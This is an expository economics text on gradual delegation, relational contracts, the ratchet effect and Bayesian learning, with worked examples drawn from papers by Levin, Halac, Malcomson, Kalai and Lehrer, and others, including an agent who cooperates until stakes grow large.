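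She has no reason to break her promise of unrestricted authority, since she earns 6 from his projects and would earn nothing if he stopped working on them. But the promise can still be a burden. The draft's example is Apple in the 1990s, when managers wanted to impose cost discipline on engineers who were used to freedom and the engineers refused to change. Li and colleagues also let a new project appear at a random time, which both sides observe. A firm that would always adopt the project if it appeared at the start may adopt it late or never if it appears later, because the firm still owes the agent the authority it promised. For the same reason, two firms that began with identical prospects can end up with different structures and profits.

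The draft also considers an arrangement with money, in which the agent pays 10 at the start of each period for the right to choose, and the principal pays him a bonus of 4 whenever he chooses her project. He would get 10 from either project, so he would choose hers whenever he could, and the same terms could apply forever if the players were patient enough. But few employees could make such upfront payments. If the agent has no cash, the draft finds that rewarding him with money is never better for the principal than rewarding him with authority, and is sometimes worse.

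### When the principal can't afford a permanent reward

Permanent authority is a credible reward in that model because the agent's favourite project is still worth something to the principal. Lipnowski and Ramos (2020), in *Repeated delegation*, study the case where she would rather do nothing than let him adopt every project. Each period's project is either good or bad, and the principal can either freeze spending, which gives both sides nothing, or let the agent decide whether to go ahead. According to *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice* (2023), the two agree about what projects are worth, but she alone bears the cost of adopting them, so he wants to adopt every project while she wants only the good ones.

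The principal rewards the agent's restraint today by letting him adopt bad projects later. But she can freeze spending whenever she likes, so her promise is credible only if her expected future payoff never falls below zero. Suppose a good project gains her 3, a bad one loses her 2, and three projects in ten are good. If he adopted every project, she would lose 0.5 a period on average. A promise to let him do so forever would be worthless, because she would freeze spending as soon as it took effect. She can promise only as many bad projects as the expected gains from future good ones will offset.

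Lipnowski and Ramos find that the best equilibria take the form of a budget with two regimes. The agent has discretion early on and later loses it, whereas a principal who could commit would keep the largest rewards for the end. Their model differs from that of Li and colleagues mainly in how much harm the agent does when he follows his own preferences. The agent may earn permanent authority if the principal can tolerate his choices. Otherwise, she can offer him freedom only for a time, and a long relationship will tend to become stricter.

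In both models, the principal knows from the start what the agent wants, and each period's opportunities are independent of the last, so she learns nothing new about what kind of agent he is. His authority depends on what the two sides owe each other, so he can lose authority without betraying her or gain it without earning more of her trust.

### Handing something over in instalments

Gradual growth can also arise when neither side has a hidden type. In *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (Kuang, Liu and Wei, 2025), everyone knows everyone else's payoffs. A firm wants an experienced worker to train a novice. Training takes him no effort, but a better-trained novice will take over some of his work and income. The firm gains more from the training than he loses, so it could compensate him, but no court can enforce a promise about how much he teaches. The firm sees the results of his teaching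 one period later.

If he taught the novice everything at once, the firm would have no reason to pay him afterwards, and if it paid him in advance, he would have no reason to teach. So he teaches in instalments, and each period the firm pays for the previous instalment because it wants the next one.

The size of each instalment follows from this. Let s be the novice's share of the expert's knowledge, and suppose that it adds s to the firm's profit each period and takes s²/2 from the expert's income. If the share rises from s(t−1) to s(t), the expert loses [s(t)² − s(t−1)²]/2 in every period from t on, and the firm pays him the present value of that loss in period t. The next instalment is worth s(t+1) − s(t) to the firm in every period from t+1 on. The firm is just willing to pay when

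d × [s(t+1) − s(t)] = [s(t)² − s(t−1)²] / 2.

With d = 0.8, the best contract for the firm runs as follows:

| Period | Novice's share of the knowledge | Payment to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Limit | 0.80 | 0 |

The first instalment is the largest, and the expert provides it before he has received anything. Later instalments shrink but never stop. If both sides knew which instalment was the last, the firm wouldn't pay for it, so the expert wouldn't provide it, and the one before would then become the last. In this example a fifth of the knowledge is never transferred, because the firm could not credibly promise to pay for it. More patient players transfer more. With these payoffs the novice's share approaches d, so raising d to 0.9 would leave only a tenth untransferred, and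 with some other payoffs sufficiently patient players eventually transfer everything. The transfer is still gradual however patient they are. Even as d approaches 1, the novice in this example learns only half in the first period and reaches 62.5% after the second.

Kuang and colleagues compare this with the Chinese car industry, where foreign manufacturers had to share technology in return for market access. General Motors and the Shanghai company SAIC set up a joint venture in 1997. SAIC launched its own brand in 2006, and General Motors was reportedly still withholding its more valuable technology in 2012. When Kuang and colleagues let experts retire, the expert teaches the novice everything before he leaves, because a well-trained novice can't hurt him once he has left.

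The instalments are necessary because nobody can take knowledge back. A principal can withdraw ordinary delegated authority, but the same reasoning should apply when she gives an agent rights she can't revoke, such as voting shares or a permanent committee seat. If she needs his cooperation in return, handing over all of these rights at once would leave her with nothing more to offer.

### When the relationship itself becomes more valuable

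*Relationship Building* (Halac, 2014) gives another reason to start small that doesn't depend on a hidden type, drawing on management consulting. Consultants and their clients tend to begin with small, safe tasks and move on to larger, riskier ones. A founder of the consulting firm Barakat & Chamberlain recalled that the firm began with $50,000 studies that bigger firms didn't want and only later moved into management work.

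In the model, the consultant may be the only one who knows how difficult the current job is, and only the client knows how much effort he has put into making it easier. Neither the difficulty nor the effort is a lasting trait. Halac (2008), an earlier draft, notes that there may be no inherently uncooperative types in such a setting. The two sides' investments in the relationship also make it more valuable over time, as each learns how the other works.

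A consultant can always claim that a job is seriously difficult and charge more. When the client can't check the claim, he must occasionally end the relationship after hearing it, or she would make it every time. Risky projects are more profitable on average, but they are more often seriously difficult, so they lead to more break-ups where neither person has done anything wrong.

A simplified calculation shows why the client and consultant start with safe projects. Suppose the consultant would gain 8 by lying, the client can check her claim 40% of the time, and he always leaves if he catches her lying. Let K be the future value of the relationship to each of them. She stays honest if K × (0.4 + 0.6 × τ) is at least 8, where τ is the probability that he leaves after a claim he can't check. Safe projects are seriously difficult 10% of the time and risky ones 40%, and a risky project earns them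 2 more in total than a safe one.

| Value of the relationship to each side, K | Smallest τ that keeps her honest | Chance of a break-up, safe project | Chance of a break-up, risky project | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 4% | 16% | Safe |
| 12 | 0.44 | 2.7% | 10.7% | Risky |
| 16 | 0.17 | 1% | 4% | Risky |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Risky |

At K = 10, the risky project adds 12 percentage points to the chance of losing a relationship worth 20 to the pair. The expected loss is 2.4, more than the extra 2 the project earns. As the relationship grows more valuable, the threat of losing it after being caught becomes a stronger deterrent, so the client can be more forgiving when he is unsure. The pair switch to risky projects when K reaches about 11.7. The chance of a break-up jumps at that point and then falls again, as it may in Halac's full model.

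If the client could always observe the difficulty, or if his effort were observable or free, they would choose the risky project from the beginning and never part. They start with the safe project because the difficulty and his effort are both hidden and the relationship is still worth little.

### Inferring the cause from the path

A principal who gives an agent more authority year after year may be screening him, as in Hua and Watson's model. She may also be repaying him for choosing her projects, or taking larger risks because the relationship has become too valuable for either side to jeopardise. An outsider who sees only the growing authority therefore can't conclude that she is learning whether to trust him. The agent's good record is evidence about his type only if she is screening him.

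Halac proposes a way to distinguish some of these explanations. In models with hidden types, she notes, the chance of a break-up typically rises until the types have separated, while in her model it falls over time for a given kind of project. She found no data on this for consultants, but cites a study of licensing contracts between Brazilian seed companies and a government research organisation, in which contracts were less likely to end after a satisfactory record.

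This test is weaker than it looked at the time. In Hua and Watson's later model, the rate of betrayal falls along with the growth rate of the stake. In their example with r = 0.1 and l = 1, about 6% of the remaining agents betray the principal per unit of time at first, and almost none do near the end. A falling break-up rate is therefore compatible with a hidden type.

We may learn more from what happens when an agent changes partners. If a consultant's early projects had mainly shown that she was competent, she could start with large projects at her next client. Halac reports that consultants tend to start small again with each new client, which suggests that part of what allowed their projects to grow was specific to the old relationship. This doesn't rule out a hidden type, because a consultant may be loyal to one client and not to another, and a new client may know little about how she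 treated the last.

If the two sides can pay each other freely and each period is independent of the last, Levin's result implies that they have no need to vary the agent's authority over time. If authority rises anyway, a likely cause is something that carries over from one period to the next. This may be the value of the relationship, as in Halac's model, knowledge that nobody can take back, or a lasting trait of the agent.

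## Why the terms must change when the agent's type lasts

Levin could keep a contract's terms the same in every period because one period revealed nothing about the next. If the agent's hidden type lasts, his conduct changes what the principal believes about him. Her new belief changes what she wants from him and which promises she would keep.

### The ratchet effect

Suppose that q tasks are worth 12√q to the principal, and that each task costs an able agent 2 and an ordinary agent 3. If she knew the agent's type, she would ask an able agent for 9 tasks, worth 36 to her, and pay him 18, leaving her 18. She would ask an ordinary agent for 4 tasks, worth 24, and pay him 12, leaving her 12. Each payment would just cover the agent's costs.

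If the principal can't see the agent's costs, an able agent can pass for an ordinary one, do 4 tasks for 12 and keep 4 after costs. To get 9 tasks from him, she has to pay 22, which covers his cost of 18 and leaves him the same 4. An ordinary agent won't take that job, because 9 tasks would cost him 27. In a single period, offering both jobs therefore separates the two types.

Now suppose there are two periods, d is 0.9, and she can commit to terms for only one period at a time. An able agent who does 9 tasks in the first period reveals his costs, so she offers him only 18 for them in the second, and he would gain nothing by leaving. His total gain is 4. If he does 4 tasks in the first period, she takes him for an ordinary agent and he keeps 4 in each period, which is worth 7.6 to him, so he hides his ability. Economists call it the ratchet effect when an agent holds back because doing well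 would lead the principal to demand more of him later.

The principal can still get an able agent to reveal himself by paying 25.6 for the 9 tasks in the first period. But with three periods, hiding is worth 10.84 to him, so she would have to pay 28.84. An ordinary agent would then take the job too, earn 1.84 and quit. To keep the ordinary agent away, she would have to ask for about 11 tasks, which is more than is efficient. If the relationship has no fixed end and d is 0.95, she would have to ask for 80 tasks in the first period. She would then earn about 209 from an able agent over the whole relationship, compared with 240 if she always treated him as ordinary.

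Laffont and Tirole (1988) studied this problem for a regulator and a firm, with a continuous range of abilities instead of just two. They found that no first-period scheme separates all the types. When the regulator is only slightly unsure of the firm's ability, the best scheme pools many types.

An able agent's record may therefore understate his ability, just as a disloyal agent's may overstate his loyalty.

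### Why agents of different ability share a grade

In the example, the able agent hides his type because the principal takes the whole gain once she knows his costs. Malcomson (2015), in *Relational Incentive Contracts with Persistent Private Information*, shows that this problem can remain no matter how the two sides divide the gain.

In Malcomson's model, the agent's ability can take any value in a range and never changes. Effort is easier for a more able agent. Courts cannot verify effort, so the principal pays a fixed wage, and she adds a bonus for effort only because she wants the relationship to continue.

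Suppose the relationship isn't valuable enough to support the efficient level of effort. Once the principal knows the agent's ability, both want the highest effort the relationship can support. At that level, the agent is indifferent between working and leaving after collecting one more fixed wage without working. A slightly less able agent who had passed for him could also collect the wage and leave, so he would expect the same future payoff. An abler agent who passes for a less able one expects a higher payoff than the agent he imitates, because he does the same job at a lower cost in every later period.

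To identify both agents, the principal has to offset this advantage in the period when they reveal themselves. Extra pay can't offset it, because money is worth the same to both. She has to ask the abler agent for so much more effort that the other would refuse. The difference in effort has to be substantial even if their abilities are almost equal. She can't make a separate jump this large for every ability in a continuous range, so some types must remain pooled.

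Malcomson illustrates the model with an agent of ability a for whom effort e costs e²/(2a). If d is 0.9, the model's condition requires the abler agent to work at least three times as hard in the period when he reveals himself as the less able one will work later. But the value of the relationship limits effort in that period too. Among the agents who can't sustain efficient effort, the most productive produces only 12.5% more than the least productive. The principal therefore can't identify any two of them in the same period.

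At this level of patience the result covers only a narrow range of agents, whose values of a differ by about 1%. If d is 0.6, the range is much wider, and the most productive agent in it produces three times as much as the least productive. Agents above the range can sustain efficient effort after revealing themselves, so the argument doesn't apply to them unless the principal takes the whole gain, as she does in the standard ratchet effect.

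The result also depends on both sides doing the best they can once they know the agent's type. If they could commit to keeping a less able agent's effort inefficiently low, an abler agent would gain less by pretending to be less able. The type must also last. If ability were drawn afresh each period, as in Levin's model, hiding it would bring no later advantage, and separating all the types would always be possible, though not always worthwhile. Malcomson argues that the result survives if ability changes rarely, under some further conditions.

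In an earlier version, Malcomson (2012), the principal can instead sort agents into a few grades, if their abilities differ enough, and treat everyone within a grade alike. While she is sorting them, all but the least able put in less effort than the relationship could support if she knew their abilities. Malcomson's examples are pay grades and Toyota's practice of dividing its suppliers into a few categories. A principal who promotes an agent learns something about his ability, but she may never learn where he stands within his grade.

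### How learning affects which promises are credible

Learning can also make it easier for a principal to keep a promise. *Nonstationary Relational Contracts with Adverse Selection* (Yang, 2013) models a labour market with two lasting types of worker. An able worker who works hard always succeeds, while an inept worker, or an able one who shirks, succeeds only some of the time. Firms can't see effort or a new worker's history, and they dismiss a worker the first time he fails.

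An able worker wouldn't fear dismissal if his next employer would pay him as much from the start. His wage therefore has to rise with his time at the firm. But if it rises too fast, the firm will do better to replace him with someone new. Success makes a raise credible because the firm becomes more confident that he is able and therefore expects more from him.

Suppose new workers are able with probability 0.6, and that able workers always succeed while inept workers succeed half the time. If a success is worth 1, a worker's expected output is 0.8 in his first period. It rises to 0.875 after one success, 0.93 after two and 0.96 after three. In the contract that is best for firms, the wage is low and flat at first, then rises by exactly as much as expected output. Firms put off the increases because inept workers are less likely to stay long enough to receive them.

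If every worker were able, a firm would learn nothing from a worker's success. A senior worker would be worth no more than a new one, so no firm could credibly promise a raise. Yang therefore finds that firms can get able workers to work hard only if the share of inept workers is neither too small nor too large.

In the example, a worker's chance of dismissal falls from 20% in his first period to 12.5%, 7% and 4% in the next three. So in Yang's model, as in Hua and Watson's, break-ups can become rarer from the start even though the types are hidden.

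In *Learning in Relational Contracts* (Kostadinov and Kuvalekar, 2019), neither the worker nor the firm knows at first whether they are a good match, so the worker has no type to hide. The firm sees both his effort and the result. Under the best relational contract, they separate if a good match seems unlikely, and the worker works hard if it seems likely. In between, he stays but puts in little effort, although hard work would produce more and teach them more about the match.

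The firm can't get the worker to work hard in the middle range because it would be paying for something he had already produced. Suppose that hard work would produce 4 and cost the worker 2, and that the two sides could get 3 in total elsewhere. They would then lose 1 this period by staying together. If what they learn is worth slightly more than 1, they should continue. But the firm would have to pay the worker 2 for his effort, and he can't count on being paid, because the firm could keep this period's output, refuse to pay, and lose only the future of the relationship, which is worth little more than 1 to both sides together.

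If they could get 5 elsewhere, staying together would make sense only if what they learned was worth at least 3. Learning worth that much would be enough to support a payment of 2. Kostadinov and Kuvalekar point out that higher unemployment benefits can therefore make such relationships more efficient.

They compare the period of low effort to a performance improvement plan, in which a firm gives a struggling employee less important work before deciding whether to dismiss him. Because results depend partly on luck, an employee may enter and leave the plan several times. In Hua and Watson's model, by contrast, the stake never falls unless the agent betrays the principal.

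### Two ways to soften the ratchet effect

A principal who deals with many agents can find it easier to keep her promises because each agent sees how she treats the others. In *Turning the Ratchet* (Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei, 2024), some agents are able and the rest are ordinary. The principal can commit to terms for only one period at a time, but everyone sees if she breaks a promise. If she does, the able agents who haven't yet revealed their type never will.

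With the costs from the first example, the principal might ask an able agent who comes forward for 12 tasks a period and pay him 36. Those tasks would cost an ordinary agent 36, so he would gain nothing by taking the job and quitting. An able agent earns 12 a period after his costs. If d is 0.99, about 40 periods on these terms are worth as much to him as hiding forever. After that, she asks for 9 tasks and pays him 18.

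Suppose one able agent comes forward each period. At any time, the principal owes favourable terms to about 40 agents, and she earns 12.4 less from each of them than she could by cutting their pay and asking for 9 tasks. Keeping her promises for another period therefore costs her about 500. If she keeps them, another able agent comes forward, and she can earn 18 a period from him instead of 12. The extra 6 a period, starting next period, is worth 594, so she keeps her promises.

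If an able agent's cost were 2.5 per task, the new information would be worth only about 238, while rewarding the agents would cost at least about 306. The principal would break her promises, so nobody would come forward. Ekmekci and colleagues find more generally that patient agents are easier to sort when their abilities differ more.

In the best contract found, some able agents reveal their type in each period, and all of them eventually do. An agent's work and pay rise sharply when he reveals that he is able, then fall. At first, the principal asks the agents who haven't revealed themselves for fewer than 4 tasks, so that able agents gain less by staying among them. As the able agents leave this group, she has less reason to keep the number low and raises it towards 4. The remaining agents therefore get more work over time, even though she thinks it less likely that any given one is able.

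The principal must always have something left to learn. If she had a fixed, finite group of very patient agents, she would have no reason to keep her promises after the last able one had come forward. He would foresee this and stay hidden, and so would the one before him. New arrivals can solve this problem. Ekmekci and colleagues also assume that able agents are not too common (fewer than two thirds of the total when the costs are 2 and 3), because otherwise the principal might want to deal only with them. The paper considers only contracts in which able agents announce themselves, so another kind might do better.

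Delegation can also soften the ratchet effect. In *Delegation and Dynamic Incentives*, Shin and Strausz study an agent who gains new private information when the principal delegates to him. They find that a "play-hardball" effect gives an efficient agent less reason to hide his efficiency, and a "carrot" effect makes an inefficient agent less inclined to collect an early payment and then quit.

The carrot effect probably works by giving an inefficient agent a reason to stay. In the three-period example, an ordinary agent would earn nothing by being honest but could earn 1.84 by taking the able agent's job and quitting. He would no longer want to take the job and quit if delegation gave him information from which he could expect to earn more than 1.84 later. The principal gives up some control, but Shin and Strausz find that delegating is worthwhile when she is very uncertain about the agent's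 efficiency.

### When the principal gives up control at once

A principal who can't commit to future terms may also delegate too much too soon. In *Full Discretion is Inevitable* (Li, 2023), only the agent knows which projects are available. The set of available projects never changes, so it is the agent's type. Each period the principal decides which projects to permit, and the agent either picks an available one or stays silent. The game ends when he picks a project. Every project benefits both sides, and at least one is always available.

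Suppose there are two projects. The agent's favourite gives him a payoff of 10 and the principal 4, while the principal's favourite gives him 6 and her 10. The probability is 0.3 that only his favourite is available, 0.2 that only hers is, and 0.5 that both are. If she permits both projects, he chooses his favourite whenever it is available, and her expected payoff is 5.2.

The principal would rather permit only her favourite project today and add the agent's favourite tomorrow if he stays silent. But if both projects are available and his discount factor d is 0.9, he will wait, because getting 10 tomorrow is worth 9 to him today. She would get the same projects as if she had permitted both at once, but some would come a period late.

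If she could commit to excluding his favourite for five periods, waiting would be worth only 5.9 to him, so he would choose hers immediately. Her expected payoff would then be about 7.7. Without commitment, the plan fails. If every agent with both projects chose hers at once, she would infer from silence that the agent had only his favourite, and she would permit it straight away. An agent with both who expected this would therefore stay silent.

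Keeping the agent uncertain about when the principal will permit everything doesn't help either. Whenever he is sure that she will do so next period, he waits for his favourite, so she does better to permit everything now. Any plan that delays this must therefore leave some chance of continued refusal in every period. But if the agent stays silent for long enough, she will expect so little from holding out that she will be certain to permit everything. Li proves that if the agent is patient enough, the principal permits everything in the first period in every equilibrium. In this example, that requires a discount factor above 0.6.

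A very patient principal who can commit to a schedule could get almost as much as if she knew which projects were available, by very slowly expanding the set of projects she permits. Without commitment, she can't carry out this plan. In Hua and Watson's model, by contrast, the stake rises slowly even though the principal can change her plan.

One reason is that the principal in Li's model gains something from even her least favourite project, while in Hua and Watson's she loses if she trusts the wrong agent. Suppose the agent's favourite project gave her a payoff of −2 instead of 4. She would never permit it, and he would know that waiting was pointless, so he would choose her favourite whenever it was available. Her expected payoff would be 7, more than the 5.2 she gets when his favourite benefits her, because she would no longer be tempted to give in.

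The principal also loses more by waiting in Li's model, because she earns nothing until the agent picks a project, while Hua and Watson's principal profits from small stakes in the meantime. So a principal can more credibly delay giving an agent full authority if he is already doing useful work and if trusting him too early could harm her.

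## How a principal learns to predict an agent

In most of the models so far, the principal knows how each type of agent would behave and only has to find out which type she has. She could instead start with a long list of ways the agent might behave and a rough idea of how likely each one is. If his actual behavior is on the list, she will eventually predict his actions almost perfectly. This does not by itself justify gradual delegation, because she can predict him perfectly at small stakes and still lose heavily when the stakes are large.

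### A grain of truth

A strategy is a rule for what the agent does after every possible history, including histories that never occur. The principal's prior gives each strategy a weight. This prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive weight e, however small, to the agent's actual strategy. Levy (2014), in *Limits to Rational Learning*, writes such a belief as a mixture, with weight e on that strategy and 1 − e on something else.

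David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that this is enough to make her forecasts accurate in the long run. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online economics lecture, sets out the theorem and a proof. The probability the principal gives a future event, such as a betrayal within the next ten years, may differ from the true probability. The largest such difference over all possible events is called the total variation distance. With probability 1, it shrinks to zero as the record gets longer, which economists call merging. The theorem requires only that the principal never give probability zero to something that could really happen, a slightly weaker condition than a grain of truth.

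Merging is demanding because it covers the whole future. Miller and Sanchirico, in *Genericity of Nowhere Weak Merging*, contrast it with weak merging, in which only the forecasts for the next period have to converge. A simulation by QuantEcon shows how far apart the two can be. Two observers watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. At the start, one of them expects heads with probability 0.11 and the other with probability 0.89. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about one percentage point, but the total variation distance between their forecasts of the whole future is still 0.23. (Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover a coin with exactly this bias, because neither observer gave that exact value a positive probability. Their forecasts converge anyway.)

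### Why the forecasts converge

By Bayes' rule, the weight that the principal puts on the true strategy after any record is

e × (probability of the record under the true strategy) / (probability of the record under her prior).

She can't expect this weight to rise or fall, because if she did, she should already have changed it. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale, and a martingale that stays between fixed limits must eventually settle. The weight on the true strategy stays between 0 and 1, so it settles. If the agent is using that strategy, the probability that the weight settles at zero is zero.

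Once the weight has stopped moving, the agent's actions no longer help the principal tell the true strategy from the others she still considers possible. Those others must then predict almost the same future as the true strategy, so her own forecast is almost right too. QuantEcon gives the exact relationship, in which the total variation distance between her forecast and the true one equals the amount she expects the ratio above still to move, divided by twice the ratio's current value. The expected movement goes to zero and the ratio doesn't, so the distance goes to zero.

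However, the principal's weight on the true strategy need not settle at 1. She might end up with 60% on the true strategy and 40% on others that will lead to the same actions from now on. She can then predict the agent without knowing which strategy he is using.

### When both sides are learning

The agent also has to forecast what the principal will do. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, study an infinitely repeated game in which each player knows his own payoffs and chooses a best reply to his beliefs about the others. If each player's beliefs give positive probability to the strategies the others really use (a "grain of truth"), the players eventually predict the course of play accurately. Their behaviour also comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching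 to another strategy.

The proof starts from merging, which means that after a long enough record, each player's forecast of what will happen is nearly right. Each player does what seems best given that forecast, so no one makes a large mistake about the path that play actually takes. But a player may still be badly wrong about what would happen if he tried something else. Kalai and Lehrer therefore consider a different set of strategies, which prescribe the same actions along the path, but if a player departs from it, the others respond exactly as he had expected. His beliefs about what would follow if he deviated are now correct, so he has almost nothing to gain by deviating. The new strategies therefore form an approximate equilibrium, and they produce almost the same play as before.

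For some twenty years, nobody knew whether play must also approach an exact equilibrium. Levy found a game with six players in which it doesn't. In that game, a mistake of size δ³ about one player's behaviour changes what four others do by δ, which is much larger when δ is small. The mistakes shrink quickly enough for everyone's beliefs to contain a grain of truth, but their effects shrink too slowly for play ever to look like an exact equilibrium. This probably matters little to a principal, who would lose almost nothing by being in an approximate equilibrium.

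The principal should care more about a corollary about hidden types. Kalai and Lehrer show that if the players begin in an equilibrium of a game with hidden payoffs, they eventually play as if they knew each other's payoffs. Levy notes that the players don't have to learn each other's types for this to happen, and that if a player's actions never depend on his type, the others will learn nothing about it.

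### Counting surprises

Neither theorem gives a number of periods, but there is a simple limit on how often the principal can be surprised. Suppose first that the agent's strategy is deterministic, so that it never involves chance. Let f(t) be the probability that she gave, just before period t, to the action he then took. Multiplying these together gives the probability that her prior gave to the whole record. This can't be less than e, because she gave weight e to a strategy that was certain to produce exactly this record. So however many periods there are,

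f(1) × f(2) × … × f(n) ≥ e.

Every time she gives the true action a probability of one half or less, the product falls by at least half. If e is 0.001, nine halvings bring the product to about 0.00195, and a tenth would bring it below e. She can therefore predict this badly at most nine times, however long the relationship lasts.

The same inequality can be written as a limit on her total error. Taking logarithms,

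−ln f(1) − ln f(2) − … − ln f(n) ≤ ln(1/e),

which is about 6.9 for e = 0.001. Each term on the left is the relative entropy between the truth and her forecast in that period. When the agent acts partly at random, the relative entropy is the average of ln(true probability / forecast probability), taken over the actions he might choose. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, shows that the expected total is still at most ln(1/e). For example, if an agent cooperates 90% of the time and the principal thinks the chance is 50%, her error in that period is about 0.37. With e = 0.001, she can expect to make an error of this size in fewer than 19 periods.

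For a deterministic agent, the largest possible number of periods in which the principal gives his action no more than a certain probability is as follows:

| Prior weight on the true strategy | Probability of one half or less | 0.9 or less | 0.99 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 21 | 229 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 43 | 458 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 65 | 687 |
| 0.000001 | 19 | 131 | 1,374 |

A principal with g = 1 and l = 9 needs to be 90% sure that the agent will cooperate before delegating for a single period is worthwhile. If the agent always cooperates, and she initially gave this a probability of only 1 in 1,000, she will be less than 90% sure in at most 65 periods. This count includes only periods in which he acts and she sees the result, so she has to give him something to do before she is sure enough to delegate.

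The limits on total error also grow slowly as the initial weight on the agent's true type shrinks. Reducing that weight from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the limits. If the prior is spread over a continuum, such as every possible frequency of cooperation, no single value has a positive weight, and the total error can grow indefinitely, though very slowly under Hutter's conditions. For one unknown frequency, a hundred times as many periods add only about 2.3 to the total error.

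No tighter limit holds in general. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* finds that a forecaster who gives equal weight to N deterministic possibilities makes at most log₂ N errors. It also finds that no method is guaranteed to do better. Suppose there are 512 strategies, one for each possible pattern of cooperation and betrayal over nine periods. Whatever the principal predicts, one of these strategies would make her wrong in all nine periods.

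The average error must also become small. Gossner and Tomala (2008), in *Entropy bounds on Bayesian learning*, use relative entropy to bound the average distance between forecasts and true probabilities. By a standard inequality, the average over n periods is at most the square root of ln(1/e)/(2n). For e = 0.001, the bound is about 0.19 over a hundred periods and 0.06 over a thousand.

### What the count is worth to the agent

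Game theorists have mainly used this limit to work out what a reputation is worth to the person who has it. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) analyses an example in which, each period, a firm chooses between high and low effort and a new customer chooses between a customised product and a standard one. She prefers the customised product if she thinks high effort is at least 50% likely. High effort earns the firm 2 if she buys the customised product and 0 if she buys the standard one. If customers were certain that the firm was ordinary, there would be an equilibrium in which it always chose low effort and earned 1 a period.

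Now suppose customers think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the firm is committed to high effort. If an ordinary firm copied a committed one, at most nine customers would buy the standard product, because each of them would have to think high effort no more than 50% likely and then be surprised to see it. At worst these would be the first nine customers, so the firm would earn nothing for nine periods and 2 a period after that. With d = 0.99, this is worth as much as a steady 1.83 a period, so there can't be an equilibrium in which the firm earns only 1. With d = 0.9, it is worth only 0.77 a period, so the argument rules nothing out.

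Mailath and Samuelson trace the counting argument to Drew Fudenberg and David Levine. They use a later proof by Olivier Gossner, based on relative entropy, which also works when customers see only a noisy sign of the firm's effort.

The guarantee in this example is for the firm. Customers come to expect high effort from a firm that keeps supplying it, but the firm may be an ordinary one, and the argument does not protect customers who buy from it when its effort drops.

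### Surprises are not losses

A limit on the number of surprises would also limit a principal's losses if every surprise caused about the same loss. Hutter derives a limit on the total loss when the loss in each period is between 0 and 1. If someone who knew the agent's strategy would lose nothing, a principal who initially gives that strategy weight e loses at most 2 × ln(1/e). For e = 0.001, this is 13.8.

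Gradual delegation breaks the assumption that losses stay within a fixed range, because it deliberately raises the stakes. If a single loss can be as large as 100, the limit rises from 13.8 to about 1,380, even if the stake reaches its maximum only once.

The inequality also doesn't determine when the surprises come. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives a limit on the errors that remain after a given history. For a Bayesian principal, this limit is the one above, with e replaced by the weight she now puts on the true strategy. It is therefore lower than it was at the start only if the record has raised that weight. A long record doesn't always raise it, even if she has predicted every action in it correctly.

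### An agent who waits for a stake of 100

Suppose the stakes are now measured in thousands of pounds instead of fractions of full authority. The principal thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent always cooperates and a 10% chance that he cooperates until the stake reaches 100 and then betrays her.

As long as the stake is below 100, he is certain to cooperate under either strategy, so good behaviour leaves the odds unchanged. The probability that he always cooperates is still 0.9 after a thousand good periods, whether the stakes were 1 or 99.

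During this time she predicts cooperation with certainty and is always right. If the agent is waiting for the stake to reach 100, she makes her first error in the period when it does, because she gives his action a probability of 0.1. The relative entropy of that one forecast is ln 10, or about 2.3, which equals the total that the bound allows for a strategy with an initial weight of 0.1. All of it falls in the period with the highest stake so far.

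Suppose the stake rises by 10 each period, starting at 10, and that g = 1 and l = 9 as before. The principal earns 450 over the nine periods up to a stake of 90. If the agent then betrays her at 100, she loses 900.

Since the record never changes her belief, the decision about large stakes is the same at the end of it as at the beginning. With d = 0.9, stopping at 99 for good is worth 990 to her. If full authority is a stake of A, where A is at least 100, then granting it is worth

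0.9 × 10A − 0.1 × 9A = 8.1 × A.

She should therefore grant full authority only if A is above about 122. If A is 150, granting it on the first day is worth 1,215, and granting it only after the nine smaller stakes is worth about 735. Starting small reduces the value by about 40%, and she learns nothing about the agent's type from it.

In a way, this depends on putting all the suspicion at a single stake. A second principal might also be 90% sure that the agent always cooperates, but spread the other 10% evenly over agents who would betray her at 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. Each time he cooperates, she can rule out one of these. After he has cooperated at 90, she is 98.9% sure that he always cooperates and sees only a 1.1% chance of betrayal at 100. The first principal, with the same record, still sees a 10% chance.

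We can't tell from the record which principal is right. If anything, it is slightly stronger evidence for the more suspicious one's view, because she gave it a probability of 1 and the other gave it only 0.91. How much good behaviour at stakes of 90 should reassure a principal about stakes of 100 depends on her initial beliefs about the stakes at which agents stop behaving well.

### Predictions on and off the path of play

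The theorem on merging applies to this agent. It concerns the future that will follow from the stakes the principal actually sets. If she plans to stop at 99, both strategies lead to the same future, and her forecast is perfect from the first day. If she plans to reach 100 in a year, her forecast of next month is perfect, but her forecast of the whole future is off by 0.1 if he always cooperates and by 0.9 if he doesn't. This error stays the same until the stake reaches 100, and then it immediately drops to zero.

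Merging gives the principal no information about how the agent would use authority she never grants, so she can learn what he would do with a stake of 100 only by giving it to him or by making him think she has.

This also means that a mistaken suspicion can last forever. Suppose that the agent would always cooperate and that full authority is a stake of exactly 100. Granting it is worth 810 to the suspicious principal and stopping at 99 is worth 990, so she stops and never learns that he would have cooperated. A Nash equilibrium can still produce this outcome. If the agent's strategy were to betray her at 100, she would be right to stop at 99, and he would never get the chance to betray her. Nash equilibrium doesn't restrict what a player would do in situations that never arise, which is why Kalai and Lehrer could choose those responses to suit the players' beliefs.

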